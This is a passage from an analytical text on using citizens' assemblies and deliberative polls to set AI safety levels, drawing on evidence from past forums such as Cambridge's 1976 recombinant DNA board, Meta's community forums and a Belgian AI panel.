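In the running example, group C would pay 3 for the second step up in safety, and every procedure described so far treats that figure as fixed. Supporters of deliberation expect such figures to change once C's members have heard the evidence and argued about it with people from the other groups. The change could be good or bad, depending on how the forum works and what information participants receive.

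### The steps of a forum

Most of the evidence comes from citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend of briefing and discussion, and then ask them the same questions again.

Suppose a government wants an assembly of 100 people to recommend a safety level. It would first invite thousands of households picked at random. Most people ignore such invitations, and those who accept tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than those who don't. So the organisers hold a second lottery among the volunteers, stratified so that the assembly matches the census on traits such as age, sex, education and region. The lottery keeps companies and campaigners from filling the room with supporters, and the stratification corrects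 for differences between the volunteers and the public, but only on the traits that the organisers measure. For this topic they should probably also match people's use of AI and their worry about it, since an invitation to discuss AI may appeal most to enthusiasts and to people who are afraid of it.

Few people take part in each deliberation. Assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*), and deliberative polls have between 130 and 350 (List, 2017, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*). In an assembly of 100, each of the five groups would have about 20 members.

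The members then receive briefing material with the arguments for and against each option, so they start from a common set of facts. For a safety level, the material would have to cover the estimated risk at each level, how many legitimate requests the safeguards would block, and the uncertainty in both figures. Organisers often ask people from opposing sides to check the text. Much of the information about a model would still come from its developer.

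Next, the members question experts. In a deliberative poll, small groups agree on questions and put them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. This lets members test the briefing and find out which claims the experts dispute.

Most of the talking happens in the small groups, to which the organisers assign people at random so that friends and allies don't sit together. Moderators in deliberative polls intervene as little as they can, try to stop anyone from dominating, and avoid steering people towards or away from agreement (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*).

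An assembly also has to draft its recommendations. A small group might write a first version for the others to amend. Drafting forces people to be specific, because "the model should be safer" has to become something a regulator could apply. It also gives influence to whoever does the writing, often a member of the organisers' staff.

The assembly ends with a vote, usually on each recommendation, and some organisers require a large majority such as 80%. A deliberative poll ends with the second survey. Participants in one poll that Democracy Journal describes didn't vote, because no political authority was waiting for their judgement.

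### Learning about an unfamiliar risk

Few people have had to decide how much risk of a cyberattack they would accept in exchange for a chatbot that refuses fewer requests. If they have no settled view, a poll records whatever comes to mind, while a forum gives them time to form a view.

List separates people's basic preferences from the opinions they build on them. Someone who has always wanted clean air may switch from favouring coal to favouring nuclear power after learning how much each pollutes. Similarly, a member of group C may always have cared about her hospital appointments but not known that an AI-assisted attack could cancel them. List adds that, besides supplying facts, discussion can lead people to notice that two of their opinions conflict, or to give weight to something they had ignored, such as the effect of a policy on strangers.

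There is good evidence that participants learn. List and colleagues examined nine deliberative polls, six of them for electricity companies in Texas. Six of the nine asked enough factual questions to measure learning, and in those the average share of correct answers rose from 45% to 67%. Opinions also changed substantially. In one of the Texas polls, the number of people whose first choice was new wind or solar plants fell from 103 to 65, while the number who put energy conservation first rose from 25 to 115. Across the nine polls, the option that could beat every other in a majority vote changed on eight of the thirteen issues.

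A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, as two versions of the running example show. In the first, discussion reveals a harm that C had overlooked, and C's values for the three steps change from 6, 3 and 2 to 7, 6 and 2. In the second, a slanted briefing plays down the danger, and B's values fall to 3, 1 and 0 and C's to 3, 2 and 1. Each group still pays 4 per step.

| | A's best level | B's | C's | D's | E's | Majority choice |
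|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C learns of an overlooked harm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A slanted briefing misleads B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the first version, the vote now reaches the efficient level, which ordinary majority voting had missed. In the second, if the original values were right, the forum does worse than no forum, because the groups lose the net gain of 23 that they would have had at level 1. An alarmist briefing can also do damage. If it led C to value the third step at 5 when it was really worth 2, the majority would choose level 3, even though the last step would cost 20 and be worth only 17 in total.

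The vote moves this easily because it depends on the groups in the middle, so someone who wanted to manipulate the assembly could ignore A, D and E and target B and C. The participants might not notice, since people also feel that they have learned something after a misleading briefing. Adding up values is steadier here, because even after the slanted briefing the five groups value the second step at 29 in total, and Samuelson's condition still favours level 2.

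### Giving reasons in public

In a forum, people have to persuade others who don't share their interests. A man who sells hacking tools may want a model without safeguards, but he can't expect to persuade a nurse by saying it would raise his profits. He has to find a reason that matters to her too, or keep quiet. Elster later called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", because even someone who only pretends to care about others may end up asking for less.

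This seems partly right, but the filter lets some unfair claims through. The salesman can ask for the same thing by appealing to freedom of research. The filter may also hold back fair claims. A member of group A might be embarrassed to admit that she would rather have the money than the extra safety, although that is a good reason for someone on a low income.

People may also misreport the evidence. List describes a jury example by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen that also applies to releasing a model. Suppose three members of a panel have each interviewed a different expert, and the panel can approve the release only if all three agree. Two of them would approve only if every expert was reassuring. The third would approve if at least one was. His report affects the result only when the other two have both heard reassuring news, and in that case he wants the model released whatever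 his own expert said. So he reports that his expert was reassuring even if that is false.

These three want different things because they accept different amounts of risk, and many members of an assembly on AI safety would differ in the same way. When members agree on how much risk is too much, they have no reason to mislead one another, because sharing what they know helps them all. When they disagree and are unsure of one another's attitudes to risk, honesty is sometimes each member's best strategy under majority voting, but not under a unanimity rule. Organisers can remove much of the temptation to mislead by having all members hear the same experts together.

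### Why a mixed group might reason better

Landemore, who with Audrey Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on AI, has long argued that including more kinds of people makes decisions better as well as fairer. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) presents a version of this argument in which democratic procedures pool knowledge scattered among many people and bring different kinds of knowledge together, so that people correct one another and think of new proposals.

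The argument is plausible when applied to a chatbot. A fraud victim knows what made the scam convincing, and a pharmacist knows how often a filter would block an ordinary question about doses. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, argues that a small group of expert developers cannot foresee all the risks of a technology that many professions use. He wants users and other affected people to deliberate with developers about how a system works and where to deploy it.

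Landemore also draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Under certain conditions, a random group of varied problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. But one of those conditions is that everyone agrees on which of two answers is better. People can often agree on that when estimating how likely an attack is, but not when deciding how much risk to accept, which is what divides A from E.

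Even on questions of fact, asking more people helps only if they are more often right than wrong. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed this for voters who make their mistakes independently. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. List points out that discussion may make each person more accurate while making their mistakes less independent. Everyone in an assembly reads the same briefing, so an error in it could mislead most of them at once.

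The argument is therefore a strong reason to include varied people when looking for harms and checking estimates, but a much weaker reason to think that the safety level they choose is correct.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The shopkeeper, the journalist and the doctor could not settle on Scan, Delay or Restrict because their majority preferences formed a cycle. Miller (1992) suggested that discussion tends to prevent such cycles by making preferences single-peaked. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, likewise argued that deliberation can create the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. Participants can still disagree about the answer, as long as they come to see the options as points on the same scale.

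List describes three stages. People first identify a common issue, then agree on how to order the options on that issue, and finally each find a favourite position in that order. In the example, the three voters might decide that the main issue is how many people can use the model in its first year. Scan allows everyone, Restrict allows a few and Delay allows nobody, so Restrict is in the middle.

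The shopkeeper ranked Restrict last because it would shut her out. Suppose she learns in discussion that her bank and her accountant could get licences and use the model on her behalf. She still likes Scan best, but now prefers Restrict to Delay. Restrict then beats Scan with the votes of the journalist and the doctor, and beats Delay with the votes of the shopkeeper and the doctor. This removes the cycle, although all three still have different first choices.

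List and colleagues tested this idea on their nine deliberative polls. For each issue, they found the ordering of the options that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings, and measured that share before and after discussion. Cycles become less likely as this share rises, and are impossible at 100%.

| Issues | Number of issues | Share before | Share after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
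| Little public attention (Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Moderate attention (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| A lot of attention (the Australian republic, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |
| **All issues** | **13** | **50.6%** | **60.7%** | **+10.1** |

Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so people didn't simply converge on the same answer. The data suggest that learning played a part, though participants could also have been copying the rankings of politicians they liked. The share rose by 14.7 points among people who scored well on the factual questions at the end, compared with 5.2 points among the rest.

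An experiment in the New Haven poll makes it more likely that the discussion itself caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. On tax revenue, most or all of the increase in each half came while that half was discussing it.

Thirteen issues are not many, and nine of them concern electricity in Texas. It is also unclear where AI belongs in the table. AI now gets a lot of attention, but few people have discussed whether to monitor or license users, so release policy may be closer to electricity planning than to the monarchy. That could change if the parties took opposite sides. The practical benefit of deliberation may also be modest, because several studies List cites suggest voting cycles are rare even without it.

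A shared scale can also leave out some objections. If the forum decides that the issue is how many people get access, the journalist will find it hard to express his objection to monitoring, even though he may regard privacy as a right that no amount of access can outweigh. List replies that weaker patterns also prevent cycles. For example, it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, and three options can meet that condition without forming a scale.

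### What can go wrong in the room

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, he and two colleagues had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other issues in separate groups. After hearing mainly arguments they already favoured, the liberals mostly became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

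An assembly chosen by lot is different because it mixes the two. List notes that researchers have found polarisation especially in like-minded groups, and that even these seem to avoid it under good conditions. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, says that deliberation can reduce polarisation, though he has a stake in the method he invented. Organisers should still check the mix at each table as well as in the whole assembly, because D and E members seated only with each other could talk themselves into demanding level 3 regardless of the drawbacks.

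The influence of confident speakers is harder to limit. Enríquez and colleagues say that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and choosing participants by lottery doesn't remove those differences. Moderators can invite quiet members to speak, and a secret ballot protects them when they vote, but by then they may have heard little from people like themselves.

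The voting rule also affects who speaks. In experiments with groups of five, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg found that women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men under majority rule. The gap narrowed when the group had to be unanimous, because the others couldn't ignore the women. Unanimity may therefore help quiet people to be heard, but it also gives members with unusual attitudes to risk a reason to lie, so an organiser has to choose between wider participation and honesty.

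The organisers also control the agenda. An assembly that has to answer "How should the company monitor users after release?" can't easily conclude that the company shouldn't release the model. The choice of experts can narrow the options just as much. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting opposing interests help set the question and letting members add options and call their own witnesses. But a weekend leaves little time for either, and a developer that pays for the event would still have a reason to prefer a narrow question.

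### When the forum and the public disagree

A successful forum can become less representative of the public. Its members start out resembling the public, but by the end they have learned things that most people haven't and may want something that most people don't.

Many participants in a national deliberative poll in Australia changed their preferences in 1999, before a referendum on replacing the Queen with a president appointed by parliament. At the start of the poll, 69 participants put that proposal first, 170 preferred a president elected by the people, and 91 preferred to keep the Queen. After the discussions, 209 put the referendum proposal first. Weeks later, about 55% of Australian voters rejected it.

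One can read the poll as an estimate of what Australians would have wanted if they had all had the same chance to learn. That is valuable, but it didn't give the participants authority to decide for everyone else. An assembly that recommended level 2 would also lack that authority if most of the public still wanted level 1. People who hadn't seen the evidence could fairly ask why they should accept a stranger's change of mind. The assembly might persuade some of them by publishing its reasons, and a government could treat its recommendation as advice or put it to a vote.

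Another response is to let more people deliberate. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a national "deliberation day", but List says it is an open question whether the effects of a small forum would appear in a whole electorate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues observe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that only participants in a deliberative poll get its educational benefits. They hope AI can make such events cheap enough for many more people to join.

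### Why a forum still needs a counting rule

After the discussion, the members still have to combine their views, and a majority vote on each point isn't enough. Suppose three members of an assembly consider three statements: that a model could help someone attack a hospital, that the developer should withhold it if so, and that the developer should withhold it. Each member would release the model unless they believed both of the first two statements.

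| | The model could help with an attack | If it could, the developer should withhold it | The developer should withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for withholding the model, and a majority also votes to release it. An assembly that approved its report paragraph by paragraph could publish this contradiction.

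List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a better counting rule can't solve the general problem. Suppose a procedure must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, treat all members alike, and apply the same rule to every statement. When the statements are logically linked in this way, no such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

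The assembly could vote only on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from them, which would lead it to withhold the model. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and release the model without an agreed reason. The first method suits a forum that is supposed to explain its decisions, and a regulator could apply the assembly's reasons to the next model. But this method would impose a decision that two of the three members oppose, and someone has to decide which statements count as the reasons.

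More discussion might help if the evidence convinced the third member that the model could assist an attack, because all the majority judgements would then support withholding it. But the second member's doubt is about what a developer should do, and she might keep it however long they talked. An assembly therefore needs to choose its counting rule before the discussion starts, when nobody knows which side the rule will favour.

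### AI moderators and summaries

Moderators, venues and travel make deliberative forums expensive, and no human could read and combine a thousand people's comments in an afternoon. Enríquez and colleagues think language models could take over much of this work. A model could group and summarise thousands of comments, prompt people to reflect before they post, and watch for abuse or unequal participation. Each extra participant would then add a little computing cost instead of more staff time. Enríquez and colleagues admit that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views.

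The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher. According to Tessler and colleagues, who include some of its creators, members of a small group each write a short opinion. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, the system produces revised versions, and the members choose among those.

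In experiments in Britain with groups of up to five people, participants endorsed an AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. The AI's first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, while its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more. The AI selects its statements through an internal election, so whoever picks the voting rule decides how much a minority counts.

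The experiments don't show how well the method would work on a larger scale. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement for thousands of people might be too bland to be useful, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected what the participants wrote. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more stages, so that people could inspect each stage. They also acknowledge that participants might misstate their opinions to influence the result, and that people who never meet may not build trust.

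Lazar and Manuali are more sceptical. They examine the use of language models to summarise comments, combine opinions, stand in for voters and moderate discussions, and conclude that models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. Their main argument is that people who lose a majority vote can see how the count produced the result, which gives them some reason to accept it, whereas nobody can fully inspect or reliably repeat the process by which a language model writes a consensus statement. Someone might also have manipulated that process with hidden instructions.

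They also doubt that broad approval of a statement shows real agreement, since people may approve of it because it is vague. All five groups could approve of "AI should be safe but useful", which is compatible with every level from 0 to 3. An AI stand-in that votes on C's behalf by extrapolating from an earlier survey would still assign the second step a value of 3, because C's members would never have met the person who could have changed their minds.

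Some of their evidence comes from a 2023 project in which models subtly changed the meaning of public comments on AI policy, and summaries have probably improved since. The argument about losers still applies with better models, though, and it is especially strong for AI safety, where the company under discussion might also have built the summariser. If its model left out a rare but serious warning, members might never know that someone had raised it.

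The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Enríquez and colleagues also want to keep language models away from formal decisions, and Tessler and colleagues don't intend the Habermas Machine to make binding policy. Lazar and Manuali welcome models that translate, simplify official information or help people follow online debate. An assembly on AI safety could use a model to translate and write drafts, show members each draft beside the comments it came from, and settle the safety level with a ballot that anyone could recount.

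## What public forums on AI and other risky technologies have shown

Governments, companies and universities have held forums on AI, but they have mostly asked people about their hopes and fears, or how a chatbot should treat its users. The closest precedent for a public decision about how much danger to accept comes from a dispute over genetics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, fifty years ago.

| Case | Participants | Question | What followed |
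|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, 1976 | 8 residents picked by the city manager | Could recombinant DNA research harm public health in the city? | The city council made almost all the board's recommendations law |
| France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, 2019–20 | 150 people drawn by lot | How can France fairly cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030? | Parliament passed some proposals, often in a weaker form |
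| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | 6,488 people in 32 countries | How far are platform owners responsible for preventing bullying and harassment? | Advice to the company |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in 4 countries | What principles should guide how AI deals with users? | Advice to the company |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should European institutions and companies focus on? | A report to politicians |
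| Book event at Harvard, 2026 | 89 members of a self-selected audience | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something similarly bad? | No decision depended on it |

### A city decides about recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. When Harvard planned a laboratory for it in 1976, biologists disagreed about the danger, and the city held public hearings. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which were poorly received, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026). The council then voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on the more hazardous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports, and created a review board. The council later extended the moratorium, so the board could deliberate before the research began.

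James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members himself. A letter to the council records his reasons (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two sides to spend their time lobbying the neutral members. He had also considered a board of scientists, but scientists were the people who disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. So he picked residents with different backgrounds, including a nurse, a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor. A lottery would have better prevented a city manager from choosing members to get a particular answer.

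Sullivan asked the board to consider research at P3, the third of four levels of laboratory containment. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, and hire consultants with his approval. The members met twice a week for four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

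They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead, but added conditions to the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Laboratories had to train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses among them and put an outsider on their safety committees. Every P3 experiment had to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory, and the city banned any experiment for which the NIH guidelines required stronger containment than P3. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. If NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, a new city committee had to approve the change.

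The ordinance works more like a capability threshold than a risk threshold, because it doesn't give an acceptable probability of an outbreak. NIH had already sorted experiments by how hazardous they seemed, and the city decided how far up that scale researchers could go, and with what precautions. People with no experience of biological research could make this decision partly because experts had already built the scale. An assembly on AI would have less existing work to draw on, since developers write their own thresholds and often leave them vague.

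The board may have been stricter than necessary. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought its rules for P3 laboratories would be safe enough for experiments that normally required P4, the highest level. But Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, said the weakened bacteria added caution without much trouble for researchers. Hayes's reasoning resembles the duty of operators in other industries to keep reducing a risk. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research since then. That supports the board's decision not to recommend a ban but can't show whether the extra conditions prevented anything.

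The board also seems to have missed the risk of deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that almost the whole debate was about accidental release and that people ignored threats such as bioterrorism. The board worked carefully for a hundred hours but did not correct this omission, because the experts on both sides were arguing about accidents.

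The ordinance applied only within the city. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, proposed a complete ban, which failed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that one councillor said scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed their own laws, which helped to reduce this weakest-link problem. Cambridge could at least inspect every laboratory that posed a direct risk to its residents, but a city can't inspect every AI developer whose model might help someone attack its hospital.

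An opinion piece in Observer (2026) credits the rules with making Cambridge the obvious home for biotechnology companies, and calls for similar local forums on AI. About 130 such companies now hold permits there, and Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, says its oversight was part of the appeal. But companies also had good reasons to be near Harvard and MIT, so the industry might have grown there anyway. It is safer to conclude that strict rules did not drive it away. The rules needed updating as the technology spread. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council called the board back in 1980 to consider commercial manufacturing.

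Nobody seems to have surveyed the members before and after the hearings, so it is hard to tell how much their opinions changed. Opponents' reactions to the result are better documented. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his proposed ban failed, but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to it. So some people on the losing side could respect the process without changing their minds.

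### What Meta asked the public

Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the company's Community Forums as "a new method for making decisions". Meta had already run a pilot on climate misinformation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the forums as deliberative polls, with representative samples of people from several countries.

The 2022 forum was about closed virtual spaces because Meta wanted advice on products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform. Harassment there mainly affects other users, who can at least leave. The problem is therefore closer to content filtering than to preventing an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

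The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers the 2023 forum on generative AI, whose participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 60% had used ChatGPT. Where users and non-users disagreed, the non-users were generally more cautious, and they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, both groups had moved towards each other's positions.

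This is a good reason to include people who don't use AI when setting a safety level. A developer that consulted only its customers would probably hear less caution than it would from the whole public. The finding also shows that discussion doesn't always push everyone in the same direction. But users and non-users may not have persuaded one another, since they had also read the same briefing and heard the same experts.

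Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, says participants in Meta's AI forums were repeatedly open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed (Siu 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*, which describes two forums). That condition is sensible for a chatbot that remembers its user's conversations, but it is little help with misuse, because telling a fraudster how a model works does not protect his victims.

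Meta's November 2025 forum, on AI wearables such as glasses, came closer to the problem of third parties. It covered the trade-offs in sharing data and who should decide where people may use the glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026)). Glasses can record bystanders who never agreed to it, so the wearer's consent isn't enough. In 2025 the Stanford lab also announced a forum on AI agents with Meta and five other companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal.

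Meta remained free to decide what to do with the advice. Even advocates who have worked on public consultation about AI consider this a weakness. Siu says that voluntary experiments aren't enough. Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that companies and governments could easily keep many of the early consultations on AI separate from their main decisions. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, urges Meta to replace its "one-off pilots" with a permanent institution.

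### A reassured panel and an alarmed audience

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government convened 60 people for three weekends in Brussels. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations, half of them to people in less favourable economic circumstances, and received 1,170 positive replies, or about 7%. They paid each participant €320 and arranged childcare. Even so, 47% of the panel had some higher education, compared with a target of 41%, according to the Belgian presidency's own report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024). Participants answered the same questionnaire at the start and end.

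The Harvard event in March 2026 was much shorter. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

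| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel: "I trust artificial intelligence" (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgian panel: the development of AI worries me (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgian panel: AI is a threat to employment (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Harvard audience: probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Harvard audience: confidence in that estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

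The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and became less worried about it, while the Harvard audience began with the case that AI could kill everyone and became more worried. Because the two groups heard such different things, neither result shows that learning about AI generally makes people more or less cautious.

The choice of speakers may also explain some of the Belgian participants' greater trust in AI. Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the organisers provided no initial briefing material and that most of the experts in the first session spoke positively about AI. The organisers then grew concerned that participants were too critical and changed the speakers for the final weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Participants completed the second questionnaire after that weekend.

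The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book on human extinction. Before the talk, their average estimate of the risk was already 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, though the Harvard audience were also told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The Harvard results are therefore weak evidence of what the general public believes, or would believe after the same event.

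The change was also smaller than one of the study's headline figures suggests. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range's midpoint to the next. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have changed more because they had more to learn from an introductory talk, or because they found it harder to spot a weak argument, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Their confidence also rose the most, after only about an hour, so organisers should be careful about treating greater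 confidence as a sign of better judgement.

Kestin and Soares measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, which is a question of fact. They also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is closer to a question of value, but 93% already agreed before the event and 96% did afterwards. Someone who agrees could still want anything from a little more safety research to a complete halt.

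The Belgian attitude scores aren't a direct guide to policy either. The panel's average agreement that AI threatens employment fell by about half, but the panel still warned of lost pay and unemployment in its final report. Its members trusted AI more, yet they wanted people to make the final decisions in medicine and war. They also suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems from the market after misuse or violations of European rules. People can reasonably feel better about a technology and still want strict rules for it, as many would say of aircraft. To find out what safety level people want, an organiser has to ask them about it directly.

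### What governments did with the results

The Belgian panel was unlikely to change any particular decision. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the first session. The organisers also encouraged members to discuss how AI might develop rather than recommend what the EU or others should do, partly because detailed advice might soon be out of date. The panel approved nine broad messages almost unanimously, and an official promised to pass them on to politicians. Members asked the authorities to follow up on their work.

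Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave an appearance of public support to policies that technology companies had already influenced. They note that the experts included no trade unions or digital rights groups, and that questioning AI development itself was outside the panel's scope. Their interpretation seems a little too harsh on the participants, who called the power of a few AI companies a danger to democracy and suggested a tax on robots. Their criticism of the organisers is stronger, because a panel that can't affect a decision gives politicians something to cite without limiting what they do.

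A government can also promise to act on a forum's proposals without fully keeping that promise, as happened with France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. He promised to send its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals in June 2020, and he rejected three almost immediately. The government and parliament then weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a reasonable alternative took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours by train.

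In early 2021 the members met again to assess the government's response and gave its treatment of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Parliament had a good claim to change the proposals, since voters had elected it and not the convention. Macron's mistake was to promise in advance that nobody would change them. The flights example is especially relevant to AI because the government kept the principle and changed the number. A regulator could likewise accept an assembly's proposal for a risk threshold, set it ten times higher and still claim to have followed the assembly's advice. Before an assembly meets, the government should therefore say who may change the assembly's figures and require them to explain any changes in public.

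More recent forums have often been local. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals for regulating and supporting the use of AI (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The centre also surveyed 734 residents, which helps show opinion beyond the assembly. Rose mentions similar efforts in Snohomish and Utah in the United States. Such forums can inform politicians, but a university can't turn their proposals into law.

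### Did the forums themselves change people's minds?

To know what a forum has changed, researchers need a control group of similar people who answer the same questions without taking part. Neither the Belgian figures nor the Harvard study includes one. This matters less for the Harvard study, because its two surveys were only about an hour apart. The Belgian questionnaires were two months apart, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act in between, which might have reassured even people who had never heard of the panel. Stanford's report on the wearables forum includes a control group, so its design is better suited to separating the forum's effect from that of the news.

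A control group still can't show whether the speakers gave a fair account. A government could test this by running two forums on the same question, with different organisers choosing the experts. If both recommended roughly the same safety level, the government could be much more confident in the result. If they disagreed, the choice of experts probably mattered, although chance differences between two small groups could also play a part.

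The Belgian and Harvard surveys also ended with the events, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. There is some evidence from other subjects that such changes can last. Fishkin and his colleagues followed up America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters, and found that participants' voting intentions still differed from those of a control group about a year later. But those participants spent a long weekend discussing familiar political issues. Opinions about AI may be less stable because the technology changes so quickly, and a safety level that an assembly accepted for one model might seem too risky or needlessly strict for the next.

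Neither Meta's forums nor the Belgian panel set a binding safety level for an AI model, and their organisers did not ask them to. Cambridge came much closer, because its board considered a specific activity and the council could regulate every laboratory in the city. The council had also stopped the riskier experiments before the board started work. If an AI company releases its model while a forum is still meeting, the members can only comment on a decision the company has already made.

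## Institutions proposed for making the decision

An assembly can recommend a safety level, but someone with power over developers has to put it into effect. The proposals for AI range from a consultation of hundreds of millions of chatbot users to committees of company directors. They differ as much in how binding their decisions are as in who takes part.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they decide | Information they get | Force of the result | How it could fail |
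|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | Chatbot users, then online groups, then citizens' assemblies | What AI should do and never do | A chatbot's questions, later other people's arguments | Moral and diplomatic pressure | Companies control the early stages |
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | Citizens from around the world | The pace of frontier AI | Probably reports from evaluators | Assurance between rivals | A rival does not trust it |
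| Frazier's council | 100 Americans chosen at random | Which three model constitutions qualify | Three months of briefing and official test results | A condition of federal contracts | Companies write most of the options |
| Congress and expert agencies | Politicians and officials | Laws, standards and penalties | Testimony under oath and test results | Law | Delay, a veto or industry influence |
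| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | People the companies choose | Standards for testing, reporting and audits | Mostly company data | Agreement among members | Standards suit the members |
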